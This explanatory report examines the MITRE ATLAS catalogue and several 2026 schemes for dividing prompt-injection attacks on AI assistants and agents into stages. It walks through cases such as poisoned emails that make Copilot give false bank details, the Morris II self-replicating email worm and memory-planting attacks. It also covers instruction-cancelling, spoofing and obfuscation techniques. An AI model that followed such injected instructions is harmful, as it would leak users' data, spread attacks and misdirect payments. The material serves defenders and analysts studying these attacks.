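- Generative AI: prompt injection has this label and the next one.
- Agentic AI, meaning models that can use tools and act with little supervision: AI Agent Tool Invocation has only this label.
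- Enterprise: this appears to mean an organisation's ordinary computers, accounts and staff. Valid Accounts, the use of stolen or abused login details, has only this label.

Unlike NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS treats agents as a class of their own. A team that runs a fraud detector with no language model, for example, can use the ATLAS labels to skip a large part of the catalogue. It should still keep the Enterprise techniques, because a thief who logs in with an employee's password can bypass the model.

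### Maturity labels

Since September 2025 every technique has had a maturity label, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

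The labels are most useful when they separate variants of one attack. MITRE lists five ways to craft adversarial data. Only Manual Modification, where the attacker changes the input by hand through trial and error, is labelled Realized. The other four, including the mathematical optimisation found in most of the research literature, are only Demonstrated. Membership inference, which researchers have studied for years, is still only Feasible.

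However, a low label doesn't mean that a technique is difficult or unlikely. Reading journals and conference proceedings for information about a target is labelled only Feasible, while reading preprints is labelled Demonstrated, even though attackers can clearly read journals too. The labels probably differ because a case study documents the use of preprints but not of journals, so a label depends on what people have written down.

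Some labels also look wrong by MITRE's own definitions. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is labelled Feasible, although its entry refers to reported frauds of $25 million and $35 million. MITRE may have reasoned that these frauds deceived people rather than AI systems, but then it is hard to see why Phishing, its parent technique, is Realized. Copying a model through queries has two entries, labelled Demonstrated when the copy serves as a proxy and Realized when the aim is theft. An organisation that defends only against Realized techniques would treat the same series of queries as a proven or an unproven threat, depending on what it thinks the copy is for.

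### Mitigations

MITRE labels each mitigation with a category (policy, AI engineering or conventional cybersecurity), the techniques it helps against, and the lifecycle phases in which an organisation should apply it. The six phases are Business and Data Understanding, Data Preparation, AI Model Engineering, AI Model Evaluation, Deployment, and Monitoring and Maintenance. For example, MITRE assigns keeping a history of where a dataset came from to the first two phases and logging a model's inputs and outputs to the last two.

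ATLAS therefore includes lifecycle stages, but they describe when to defend, not when the attack takes place. These times can be far apart. For example, an organisation should record where its data came from while preparing it, but the record may become useful only when a deployed model starts to misbehave.

ATLAS includes a short explanation of each link between a mitigation and a technique. For example, Memory Hardening protects what an AI agent stores between conversations. ATLAS explains how limiting what the agent may save and being able to roll back bad records help against an attacker who plants instructions in that memory.

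ATLAS uses the word "mitigates" for measures that give very different degrees of protection. Limiting the computing time that one request can use directly prevents some attacks that run up a victim's costs. The AI Red Team mitigation is linked to 33 techniques and sub-techniques, more than most defences, but a red-team exercise prevents attacks only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds. Anyone counting how many techniques their mitigations cover should therefore count measures that block attacks separately from those that only find weaknesses.

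### The format of a case study

A case study begins with a description of the event and a few fixed fields. MITRE records the type (Incident or Exercise), the actor, the target, the date and, for most incidents, who reported it. Another field gives the precision of the date. An event known only to have happened in 2020 has the date 1 January 2020 in the file, so a program that ignores the precision field will treat that as the exact date.

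The procedure follows as a series of steps, each with a tactic and a technique. The 2026 format also provides for a step number and a "leads-to" link from one step to another. Numbers give only the order, whereas links could in principle show that two separate preparations both fed into a later step. However, the name "leads-to" doesn't make clear whether one step made the other possible or only came before it.

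The layout of the file containing the case studies also changed. The older layout put tactics, techniques and mitigations inside a matrix and case studies in a separate list, according to a copy of MITRE's documentation from spring 2026 held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The newer layout gives each kind of entry its own top-level section and stores the connections between entries separately. Software written for the older file needs changes before it can read the newer one.

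According to the same documentation, the ATLAS website automatically checks the format of any case study a user uploads. The check catches a missing field or a badly formatted date, but human reviewers have to judge whether the event happened as described.

### What counts as evidence

Of the first 58 case studies in the July 2026 file, MITRE classes 18 as incidents and 40 as exercises. Security companies, university researchers and in-house red teams therefore carried out most of the attacks that ATLAS documents. They choose targets that interest them and have little reason to publish failed attempts. The case studies are thus good evidence that an attack is possible but poor evidence of how common it is. Counting how often a technique appears in them mostly measures what researchers have been working on.

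A case study labelled "Incident" doesn't necessarily describe an attack that a criminal carried out. In one, the "actors" were researchers who found that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code open to anyone who registered an account. In another, criminals were selling a deepfake tool for getting past identity checks, and the steps describe how a buyer could use it, not what any particular buyer did.

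Some attacks classed as incidents also failed. Check Point Research found malware containing a prompt injection aimed at AI-based malware detectors, but the injection had no effect on the models it tested. An attacker got destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error kept them from running. Both are evidence of real attempts, but a reader who takes "Incident" to mean "successful attack" will overestimate the danger, especially since the Realized label requires only that a threat actor used a technique, not that it worked.

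Exercises can involve people who never agreed to take part. One researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for an AI assistant, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE counts this as an exercise because the add-on only displayed a warning, but it is better evidence of how real users behave than a laboratory test would be.

Several incidents involve no attack on a model. The attackers who compromised PyTorch, a widely used software library for machine learning, uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one that PyTorch needed. This could have happened to any software project. Such cases belong in a catalogue for people who defend AI systems, but they provide no evidence for the two tactics that exist only in ATLAS.

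The number of independent sources varies as well. Anthropic is the victim, the reporter and the only source cited in the case study on three Chinese companies' campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The references for the case study on a man who used wigs and forged licences to claim at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits include the US Justice Department's announcements of his indictment and sentence. ATLAS has no field for the strength of the evidence behind a case study, so readers have to check the references themselves.

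### How the catalogue has grown

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. It got its website and present name in June 2021, when MITRE (2021) counted 13 case studies, all written in the last three months of 2020. The table combines MITRE's own counts with two technique counts from outside sources. The November 2025 count comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, and the May 2026 count comes from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of the data file. The case-study figures for those two months come from the creation dates in the July file.

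| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | | 57 |
| July 2026 (2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 | at least 59 |

ATLAS launched with 14 tactics that MITRE had imported unchanged from ATT&CK. Judging by the creation dates in the current file, MITRE replaced ten of them with its own versions in January 2022 and dropped the other four. It then restored Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025, which brought the total back to 14.

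Many of the recent additions concern AI agents. The September 2025 release added techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity, such as poisoning an agent's memory or reading its configuration to find out which tools it has. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a project that MITRE started in 2024 with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Banks, security vendors and technology companies contributed, including JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. These companies see many attacks that academics don't, but the catalogue will reflect the systems they run and sell.

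The same project moved ATLAS to monthly releases, which keeps it current but makes old records harder to compare with new ones. For example, Publish Poisoned Datasets was a technique in May 2026 but had become a sub-technique of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts by July, even though ATLAS had 101 techniques in both months. Anyone who codes an attack with ATLAS should therefore record which release they used.

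## Stage models for attacks on language-model applications and agents

ATLAS places prompt injection under a single tactic and does not specify what the attacker does next. This mattered little with the first chatbots, because attackers could rarely obtain more than forbidden text. Applications built on language models now read email, remember past conversations and run programs, so one injected instruction can start a much longer attack. In 2026 several research groups proposed ways to divide such attacks into parts, but they disagree about whether those parts should be stages.

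### The promptware kill chain

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that hides what attackers do once their text is inside. They use the word promptware for text, images or sound that an attacker feeds to an application so that its language model misuses the application's permissions. Their first version, from January 2026, had five stages. A revised version, with Feldman as a fourth author, has seven:

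1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions enter the context window, which is everything the model reads before it answers. They may arrive directly or through an email, web page or calendar entry.
2. Privilege escalation: the attacker gets the model to do something it would normally refuse, usually by jailbreaking it. There is no administrator account to take over, so "privilege" means what the model is willing to do.
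3. Reconnaissance: the injected instructions make the model find out which tools and data it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive beyond a single run of the model. Instructions in a stored email work only when the application retrieves that email, which becomes less likely as newer messages pile up. Instructions in an assistant's long-term memory work in every conversation.
5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls.
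6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, applications or devices. For example, an email assistant may copy the instructions into outgoing messages, or a company's software may copy a customer's support ticket into the system its developers use.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or operates devices in the victim's home.

In one demonstration, researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The instructions reached Google's assistant when the victim asked about upcoming meetings (initial access). They gave the assistant a new role and told it to wait until the victim said something like "thank you" (privilege escalation). The invitation stayed in the calendar (persistence), the assistant opened Zoom (lateral movement), and the phone streamed video of the victim (action on objective). The attack had five of the seven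 stages, all except reconnaissance and command and control.

### Which stages depend on which

In the promptware chain, all stages other than initial access depend on it, and command and control also depends on persistence, because an instruction to keep checking for new orders has to remain in effect after the answer in which it arrived. These are the only two firm dependencies, whereas each step in the 2011 intrusion kill chain needs the one before it. The January version treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence.

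The remaining stages are optional. An attacker does not need a jailbreak if the model would carry out the injected instructions without one. Nassi and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

Reconnaissance also comes later in the promptware chain than in the 2011 kill chain. It came first in 2011 because intruders had to study an organisation from outside before they could write a convincing email to it. In the promptware chain it follows entry, because attackers can use the compromised model to find out what it has access to. Attackers still need to learn some things beforehand, such as whether an assistant reads the titles of calendar events, and they may test different wordings on their own accounts. The promptware chain has no stage for this work because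 it starts at entry.

Because of these differences, an investigator can no longer infer all the earlier steps from a later one. Someone who finds planted instructions in an assistant's memory knows that they entered the context window, but not whether the attacker needed a jailbreak or did any reconnaissance.

They also weaken the idea that a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one stage. Making a model resist jailbreaks won't stop an attack that doesn't need a jailbreak. Every attack needs initial access, but Nassi and colleagues believe nobody can reliably prevent it, because language models don't separate instructions from data.

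### Are attacks getting longer?

Nassi and colleagues coded 36 incidents and studies from 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many stages they found. The averages are calculated from their counts.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |
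| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 |

The paper gives inconsistent counts of the attacks that reached four or more stages. The count is at least 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction, but a recount of the individual codings gives 22. The figure of 15 is correct for 2025–26 alone. No attack has more than five stages.

Nassi and colleagues conclude that attacks have progressed from two or three stages to "routinely" four or more, and that persistence and lateral movement are now standard. Their counts support this only weakly. Most of the rise happened between 2023 and 2024, but only three attacks date from 2023. The share with at least four stages then rose from 7 of 12 (58%) in 2024 to 15 of 21 (71%) afterwards. If two more of the 2024 attacks had reached four stages, the share would have fallen instead. The first five-stage attack dates from March 2024, and no later attack has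 had more than five. Lateral movement appears in 8 of the 21 most recent attacks, too few to call it standard.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem, because Nassi and colleagues chose prominent ones, and most of these are demonstrations by researchers. One researcher, Johann Rehberger, produced 12 of the 36 cases, and eight of the 36 date from August 2025. Researchers get little attention for repeating a simple injection, so their demonstrations would probably become more elaborate whether or not criminals changed their methods.

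The coding is also generous in places. It counts the calendar attack as persistent because the invitation stays in the calendar. By that standard, almost any injection that arrives by email or calendar is persistent from the start. The coding also treats the assistant opening another app on the same phone as lateral movement. A stricter coder might give this attack three stages instead of five. Nassi co-wrote both the calendar study and the study of the email worm Morris II, which is coded as persistent for the same reason.

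The number of stages also depends on how the chain's creators divide an attack. In October 2024, Rehberger showed that an attacker could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch new commands from GitHub. This attack has five stages in the revised chain but would have four in the January version, which didn't count command and control as a separate stage.

Reconnaissance seems to be almost absent from the 36 attacks. The codings contain 136 stages, of which 18 are persistence, 11 are lateral movement and 2 are command and control. The other four stages account for the remaining 105, slightly under three per attack, and initial access, privilege escalation and a final action would make up nearly all of these. One likely reason for so little reconnaissance is that researchers who demonstrate an attack already know what the product can do.

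Attacks therefore differ mainly in persistence and lateral movement, both of which depend on the product's features. For example, attackers could not poison a chatbot's memory until chatbots had memory. The codings are good evidence that newer products make longer attacks possible, but they provide little evidence of what real attackers do.

A higher count doesn't necessarily mean a worse attack, either. In some demonstrations, the injected text made an AI agent run ordinary malware, which then set up its own persistence and connection to the attacker. Nassi and colleagues don't count that connection as promptware command and control, because it works without the language model, even though the attacker may control the whole machine.

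Records of real attacks would be better evidence, but they are hard to obtain. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. So people do plant injections in large numbers, but a scan finds only the text. It can't show how many stages an attack has, because that depends on what happens when a model reads the text.

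### OpenClaw and the manipulation of context

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. It can use the command line, files and a browser. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories about the agent from 31 January to 15 April 2026. The paper classifies each flaw by the part of the system it affects and the stage of an attack at which it is useful.

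Their chain takes five of its six stages from ATT&CK and adds Context Manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model treats as true so that it chooses to do what the attacker wants. A dash in the table means that a scheme has no separate stage for the event.

| What happens | Intrusion kill chain (2011) | Promptware | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker studies the target from outside | 1. Reconnaissance | – | – |
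| Attacker builds the weapon | 2. Weaponization | – | – |
| Malicious content reaches the target | 3. Delivery | 1. Initial access | 1. Initial Access |
| Target begins to act for the attacker | 4. Exploitation | 1. Initial access; 2. Privilege escalation | 2. Context Manipulation; 3. Execution |
| Attacker explores from inside | – | 3. Reconnaissance | – |
| Attacker gains a lasting presence | 5. Installation | 4. Persistence | – |
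| Attacker sends new orders | 6. Command and control | 5. Command and control | – |
| Attacker obtains passwords or access tokens | – | – | 4. Credential Access |
| Attacker widens what the agent may run | – | – | 5. Privilege Escalation |
| Attack spreads | – | 6. Lateral movement | – |
| Attacker achieves the aim | 7. Actions on objectives | 7. Actions on objective | 6. Impact |

The two newer chains define "privilege escalation" differently. Nassi and colleagues use it to mean getting the model to do what it would otherwise refuse, while Suwansathit and colleagues use it to mean gaining the power to run more commands, for instance by changing the list of approved programs. An analyst who adds up "privilege escalation" across records from both schemes would be counting two different things.

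Context Manipulation is less new than Suwansathit and colleagues suggest. ATT&CK may have had no equivalent, but ATLAS already lists prompt injection and memory poisoning as techniques. A separate stage is still useful because a malicious message can reach an agent and have no effect, and a record of initial access alone doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded.

One attack path in OpenClaw worked like a true kill chain, in which each step made the next one possible. The agent could choose the address of the gateway, the program that relays messages between OpenClaw's parts. If an attacker got the agent to choose the attacker's server, OpenClaw would try to log in there and give away its access token. With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway, add programs to the list of approved commands, and then run a command on the user's computer. OpenClaw's developers have since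 closed the gaps.

An attack that used a malicious add-on went through far fewer stages. The add-on was presented as a source of financial data, and its instructions to the agent included a requirement that the user first install another program. The agent passed this on, and a user who followed the advice installed malware. Because the agent ran nothing itself, OpenClaw had no commands to check, and the attack went from Context Manipulation to Impact, skipping three stages.

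Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the agent's context window, compared with 121 for the gateway and 119 for the connections to messaging apps. The low count doesn't show that Context Manipulation is rare, because an advisory usually describes a flaw that developers can fix, such as a missing identity check, and a model's tendency to treat its input as true is not that kind of flaw. Some of the messaging flaws also help an attacker get text into the model's input.

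*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) gives success rates for attacks on OpenClaw and several related products. For most combinations of product and attack type, reconnaissance and discovery succeeded 50% to 100% of the time. Success rates were lower for later stages such as persistence, privilege escalation and exfiltration. It therefore seems quite easy to get agents to reveal what they can access. Reconnaissance hardly features in the 36 promptware cases, but it may matter more to a real attacker, who doesn't know how a victim has set up their agent. The success rates are for separate stages, so they don't show how often a single attack gets from the first stage to the last.

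### Classifying the text instead

Damianakis and Psounis reject stages as the basis for a taxonomy of prompt injection. An attacker can send the same text by email or through a web page and use it to steal data or to spread the attack further. The way the text is built stays the same in each case, so their taxonomy, PIAtlas, classifies only that and leaves out the delivery, the attacker's goal and the method used to find the text.

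They start from a simplified account of what a model does with an instruction. It reads the text, works out who it comes from, weighs it against other instructions, considers the reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation and chooses a form of answer. An attacker can interfere with each of these decisions by changing a different part of the text, which gives six classes:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | A defence that targets it |
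|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions | Training the model to rank instructions by source |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitating the format of a system message | Marking untrusted text clearly |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Encoding or translating it | Decoding text before checking it |
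| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Posing as the user's boss | Verifying authority outside the conversation |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Inventing a world with other rules | Training the model to behave consistently in any role |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | Forbidding a refusal | Checking the output |

This shows differences between techniques that the promptware chain groups together. Role-play, encoded text and a plain order to ignore earlier instructions can all count as privilege escalation, but a filter that decodes hidden text will not stop role-play.

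To see which classes occur in practice, Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and labelled 8,663 of them. They used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to assign the labels, which closely matched those that one of the researchers gave to a sample of 300. The labelled set includes templates from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 instructions from a competition in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant.

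Obfuscation appears in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition templates, structural spoofing in 35% and 76%, and social engineering in 29% and 67%. The benchmarks commonly used to test agent defences cover only two to four of the six classes, so a defence can score well on them without being tested against the other classes. But only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this competition and one other succeeded, so the competition percentages show what people try against a defended system, which may differ from what works.

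Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether six classes are enough. They went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. The test is weaker than it sounds because they set aside 709 of the categories as not being about construction, and they decided what counts as construction. Their labelling rules also put any injection that fits no other class under instruction manipulation, so a new kind of attack could easily end up there unnoticed.

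Real incidents raise a harder problem for the approach. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 and found that all included instruction manipulation and none combined more than three classes. They concede that delivery was decisive in many of them. For example, some attackers hid text in web-page comments or extracted data by making the application load an image from an address that contained the data. PIAtlas deliberately excludes such tricks, but a stage model can include them.

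### Parts and stages

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, takes a position between the two. McHugh works at Preamble, a security company that reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, before it had a name. The model breaks an attack into seven components:

- Carrier: the harmless-looking content around the instruction, such as a bug report.
- Delivery vector: whether the injection is direct or indirect.
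- Concealment: whatever hides the instruction from people or filters.
- Context-break: text that seems to end the current task, so that the model treats what follows as a new instruction.
- Privilege escalation: text that overcomes a refusal or steers the agent into misusing access it already has.
- Payload: what the attacker wants done.
- Return channel: the route by which results get back to the attacker.

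An attack need not have all seven. For example, ATLAS includes a malware sample whose injection failed to fool AI-based detectors. The attacker only wanted the detectors to give the wrong verdict, so the attack has no return channel, and a defender who waits for data to leave the system would not detect it.

McHugh also compared the components with the promptware stages and found a many-to-many relation. Initial access involves the delivery vector and often the carrier and concealment. The payload is involved in five stages: reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. The return channel serves both actions on objective and command and control. The comparison omits the context-break, although this component gets the model to treat data as instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues' Context Manipulation would be the obvious stage for it.

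A network intruder usually carries out the stages one after another, with different tools, but an attacker who uses prompt injection can put the instructions for several stages into one message. A filter that blocks the message prevents all of those stages. If the message gets through, they may follow one another within a single response, leaving the defender little time to react between them.

McHugh also corrects the promptware chain's equation of privilege escalation with jailbreaking. In EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email could make the assistant disclose data it already had permission to read. McHugh classifies this as misuse of existing access because the attack didn't depend on overcoming the model's safety training. An analyst who expects a jailbreak in every attack may misclassify cases like this.

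The component model has had less testing than PIAtlas. McHugh cites a study where a different taxonomy raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0%, but accepts that this doesn't validate the seven components. Analysts may also disagree about where one objective in a payload ends and the next begins. McHugh uses the growing number of promptware stages as evidence that attackers succeed by recombining components, so the problems with that trend also affect this argument.

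### What each approach implies for defenders

If Nassi and colleagues are right, defenders should assume that malicious text will get in and limit what it can do. An assistant with no long-term memory, few connected tools and a rule that users must confirm important actions should suffer less damage than one without these limits, even if both are equally easy to inject. This advice applies whether or not attacks are getting longer. Defenders following it need to look at final actions as well as the stages before them, because an attacker can skip intermediate stages.

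Suwansathit and colleagues expect checks on tool calls to miss Context Manipulation, because a manipulated agent's request looks like any other. Their claim that this can make a policy irrelevant goes too far, since a rule that blocks a command will block it however the model has been manipulated. In the gateway attack, a rule against remote changes to the list of approved programs would have stopped the attacker even with a stolen token. The limitation applies to actions that the policy has to allow for ordinary work, such as sending an email. For these, it helps to know where an instruction came from. OpenClaw's developers took a step in this direction by labeling messages from other agents, which the system had previously stored as if the user had typed them.

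PIAtlas instead predicts that a defence will fail against constructions it was not built for. A developer can test this by running a filter against each of the six classes separately. The component model suggests that filters based on wording will keep failing, because an attacker can request the same action in countless ways. McHugh therefore recommends recording which tool the attacker wanted to use and to what effect.

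*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) divides an attack into five stages: retrieval of the malicious text, bypassing of defences, the agent's call to a tool, the details of that call and the overall success of the attack. The stages differed considerably in difficulty and in how well results held up on unfamiliar data. The proposed detector combines text analysis with stage checks, rule-based warning signs and a comparison between the user's request and the agent's actions. On several public benchmarks, it balanced catching attacks against avoiding false alarms better than existing detectors did. However, the stage checks are only one part of the detector, and nobody has yet reported how it performs inside a working email agent.

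## Mapping an attack to stages, step by step

Mapping an attack means turning an account of it into a list of steps, each labelled from a chosen scheme. The account is usually an incident report or a researcher's write-up, which mixes guesses with observations and may not describe events in the order they happened. Separating the guesses from the observations and working out the order takes more judgement than looking up labels. The procedure here uses ATLAS, but it works with any stage model that has written definitions.

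### The procedure

1. Collect the evidence. Go back to logs, recovered files and the first-hand account, because summaries drop details and smooth over gaps. Note which release of the scheme the coding will use.
2. Split the account into single actions. Each should have one actor, one thing done and its own piece of evidence. Keep what the attacker did apart from what the victim or the software did in response.
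3. Name the attacker's goal for each action in plain words, before opening the catalogue. If the evidence fits two goals, write down both.
4. Choose the technique whose description fits the action. Then, from the tactics that the catalogue assigns to that technique, take the one that matches the goal. If none matches, record the mismatch.
5. Mark each step as observed, inferred from other evidence, or only possible.
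6. Link two steps only if the later one needed the earlier one. Coming first is not enough.
7. Have a second person code the same evidence without seeing the first coding. Compare the two lists of actions first, then the goals, then the techniques, and keep a record of the disagreements.

In the bank example, the thief trained the copy of the detector out of the bank's sight, so the bank can at best infer that step. The bank also cannot tell what the early payments were for until the fraud occurs, since a customer might have sent the same ones.

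### A worked example: the Copilot demonstration

In August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity showed how an outsider could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to give an employee the wrong bank details for a payment. Copilot answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up stored text related to the question and passes it to the language model. The stored text includes the user's email, so a message from a stranger can influence an answer.

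The table paraphrases MITRE's ATLAS case study AML.CS0026. The number after each tactic is its position in the ATLAS matrix, counted from the left.

| Step | What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | The researchers find that Copilot indexes every email a user receives, even unopened ones | Reconnaissance (1) | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
| S01 | They use Copilot, both to develop the attack and to carry it out | AI Model Access (4) | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
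| S02 | They work out which markers separate the parts of Copilot's input | Discovery (10) | Discover LLM System Information: Special Character Sets |
| S03 | They work out which search function Copilot can use | Discovery (10) | Discover LLM System Information: System Instruction Keywords |
| S04 | They write text that a question about bank details will retrieve | Resource Development (2) | Retrieval Content Crafting |
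| S05 | They write instructions for Copilot and refine them on a separate instance | Resource Development (2) | LLM Prompt Crafting |
| S06 | They email the text and instructions to a user at the target organisation | Initial Access (3) | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| S07 | They disguise the instructions so that the recipient won't notice them | Defense Evasion (8) | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
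| S08 | The email stays in the index, where later searches can retrieve it | Persistence (6) | RAG Poisoning |
| S09 | The retrieved text looks to the model like an extract from a real document | Defense Evasion (8) | False RAG Entry Injection |
| S10 | Copilot follows the attacker's instructions | Execution (5) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| S11 | Copilot relies on the attacker's email and ignores other search results | Privilege Escalation (7) | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
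| S12 | The answer carries a citation that makes it look trustworthy | Defense Evasion (8) | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation: Citations |
| S13 | The user pays the attacker | Impact (16) | External Harms: Financial Harm |

The 14 steps use ten tactics. The sequence moves left in the matrix three times: from Discovery to Resource Development after S03, from Defense Evasion to Persistence after S07, and from Defense Evasion to Execution after S09. Discovery came before Resource Development because the researchers could study Copilot as ordinary users, so they explored the product before they sent the victim anything. An intruder in a company network would have had to gain access before exploring it.

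Discovery and Resource Development each occur twice, in consecutive steps. Defense Evasion occurs three times, at separate points, and the attacker deceives a different target each time: in S07 the person who receives the email, in S09 the model, and in S12 the person who reads the answer. An analyst who reduced the case to a list of tactics would record Defense Evasion only once and omit these differences.

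The attacker does nothing between S06 and S13. One email produces all the effects in between, and they begin only when the user asks Copilot about the right company's bank details. That question isn't listed as a step, although the attack fails without it. S07 is also out of sequence if the steps are numbered chronologically, because the researchers must have disguised the instructions before sending them. It seems to be listed at the point where the disguise takes effect.

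S13 is the only step that MITRE words as a condition, with the harm following if the victim makes the transfer. A careful coder would mark S13 as possible and the other 13 steps as observed in a demonstration. S13 does not belong in a count of financial losses from attacks on AI.

The links between the steps are less reliable than the labels. In the file, each step leads only to the next, from S00 to S13. By the rule in the procedure, S04 should not lead to S05, because the researchers could have written the instructions without first writing the bank details. Both should lead to S06, and so should S00, because the researchers chose email on the basis that Copilot would index it. The link from S07 to S08 is more misleading because it implies that the email had to be disguised to stay in the index. Copilot indexed emails whether or not anyone had read them, so disguise helps the attacker only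 if a suspicious recipient would otherwise have deleted the message or warned somebody.

A second coder could reasonably disagree about two labels. ATLAS labels S11 as Privilege Escalation, but the attacker narrowed what Copilot's search would use and gained no new permission. Execution, which ATLAS also allows for this technique, fits at least as well. S05 includes trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot, which could be coded as its own step, Verify Attack. That would add AI Attack Staging as an eleventh tactic.

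The number of steps also depends on how finely the coder divides the attack. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024), a conference talk on attacks of this kind, divides them into only three parts: a way in, control over the model's instructions, and a way to cause harm. ATLAS has such fine labels for this case partly because the same people supplied both the case and the labels. According to Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, the case study came out of a collaboration in which MITRE also took many new techniques from a catalogue that Zenity had helped start. The goals in the record are unusually certain because they come from the attackers' own knowledge, but the close fit between the attack and the labels is not independent evidence that the labels work well on other attacks.

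### Two codings of the Morris II worm

Morris II is a worm that researchers built in 2024 to spread between AI email assistants. The assistant receives an email containing instructions to it and stores the message with the rest of the user's mail. When the assistant later retrieves the message while drafting a reply, the instructions make it put private data and a copy of themselves into the reply. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process repeats.

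MITRE mapped the worm to ATLAS (AML.CS0024), and Nassi and colleagues mapped it to the promptware chain. The table compares their labels for each event. A dash means the mapping leaves out that event.

| Event | ATLAS | Promptware chain |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers use the public interface of the model behind the assistant | AI Model Access | – |
| They test instructions on it | Execution | – |
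| The email arrives and the assistant stores it | Execution | Initial access (begins); persistence |
| The assistant retrieves the email and follows the instructions | Execution | Initial access (complete); privilege escalation |
| The reply contains a copy of the instructions | Persistence | Lateral movement |
| The reply contains private data | Exfiltration | Actions on objective |
| Users suffer from the leak | Impact | Actions on objective |

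Each coding uses five distinct labels, but the only one they share is persistence. They apply it to different events, the copying in ATLAS and the storage in the promptware chain. The ATLAS coding includes no lateral movement.

The case study's age is part of the explanation. MITRE created it in March 2025, seven months before restoring the Lateral Movement tactic. However, MITRE revised the case study in March 2026 and the copying is still under Persistence, so age can't be the whole reason.

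The definitions also differ. ATLAS limits Lateral Movement to the victim's AI environment, which may not include a stranger's inbox, while the promptware stage explicitly includes spread to other users.

Copying both spreads the worm and helps it survive. Each copy is a new infection in the network of users, and also a fresh message that an assistant may retrieve when older ones are no longer retrievable. A scheme that allows only one label per action forces the coder to choose between two correct descriptions.

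If Nassi and colleagues had coded the copying as persistence, Morris II would have four promptware stages instead of five, because they had already counted persistence once. The first five-stage attack in their data would then date from August 2024 instead of March. ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT that they also code as self-replicating, would also drop to four stages, leaving seven five-stage attacks instead of nine.

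ATLAS also codes similar steps inconsistently. In the Copilot record, sending the malicious email is Initial Access and its presence in the index is Persistence, while a single Execution step covers both in the record for the Morris II worm. Testing instructions in advance falls under Resource Development in the Copilot record and under Execution in the worm's. If MITRE coded the worm's email as it did the Copilot one, and counted the copying as Lateral Movement, the worm would have seven tactics instead of five, without any new fact about the attack. Stage counts are therefore comparable only among attacks coded by the same written rules. Nassi and colleagues define their stages, but they describe no procedure for applying the definitions and no second coder.

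### Common errors

The most common error in published records is probably coding a possible step as one that happened. The words "could", "may" and "if" usually mark such steps. ATLAS is right to class the hijacking of computers running Ray, a framework for large AI workloads, as an incident, because attackers had been exploiting exposed machines for at least seven months. The researchers who investigated found cryptocurrency miners and signs of remote control. But the ATLAS record also includes a step in which attackers replace the victims' models with malicious versions, and the only support for it is that they could have found the necessary access tokens. ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise but doesn't label individual steps this way, so a program that counts techniques will count this one as part of a real incident.

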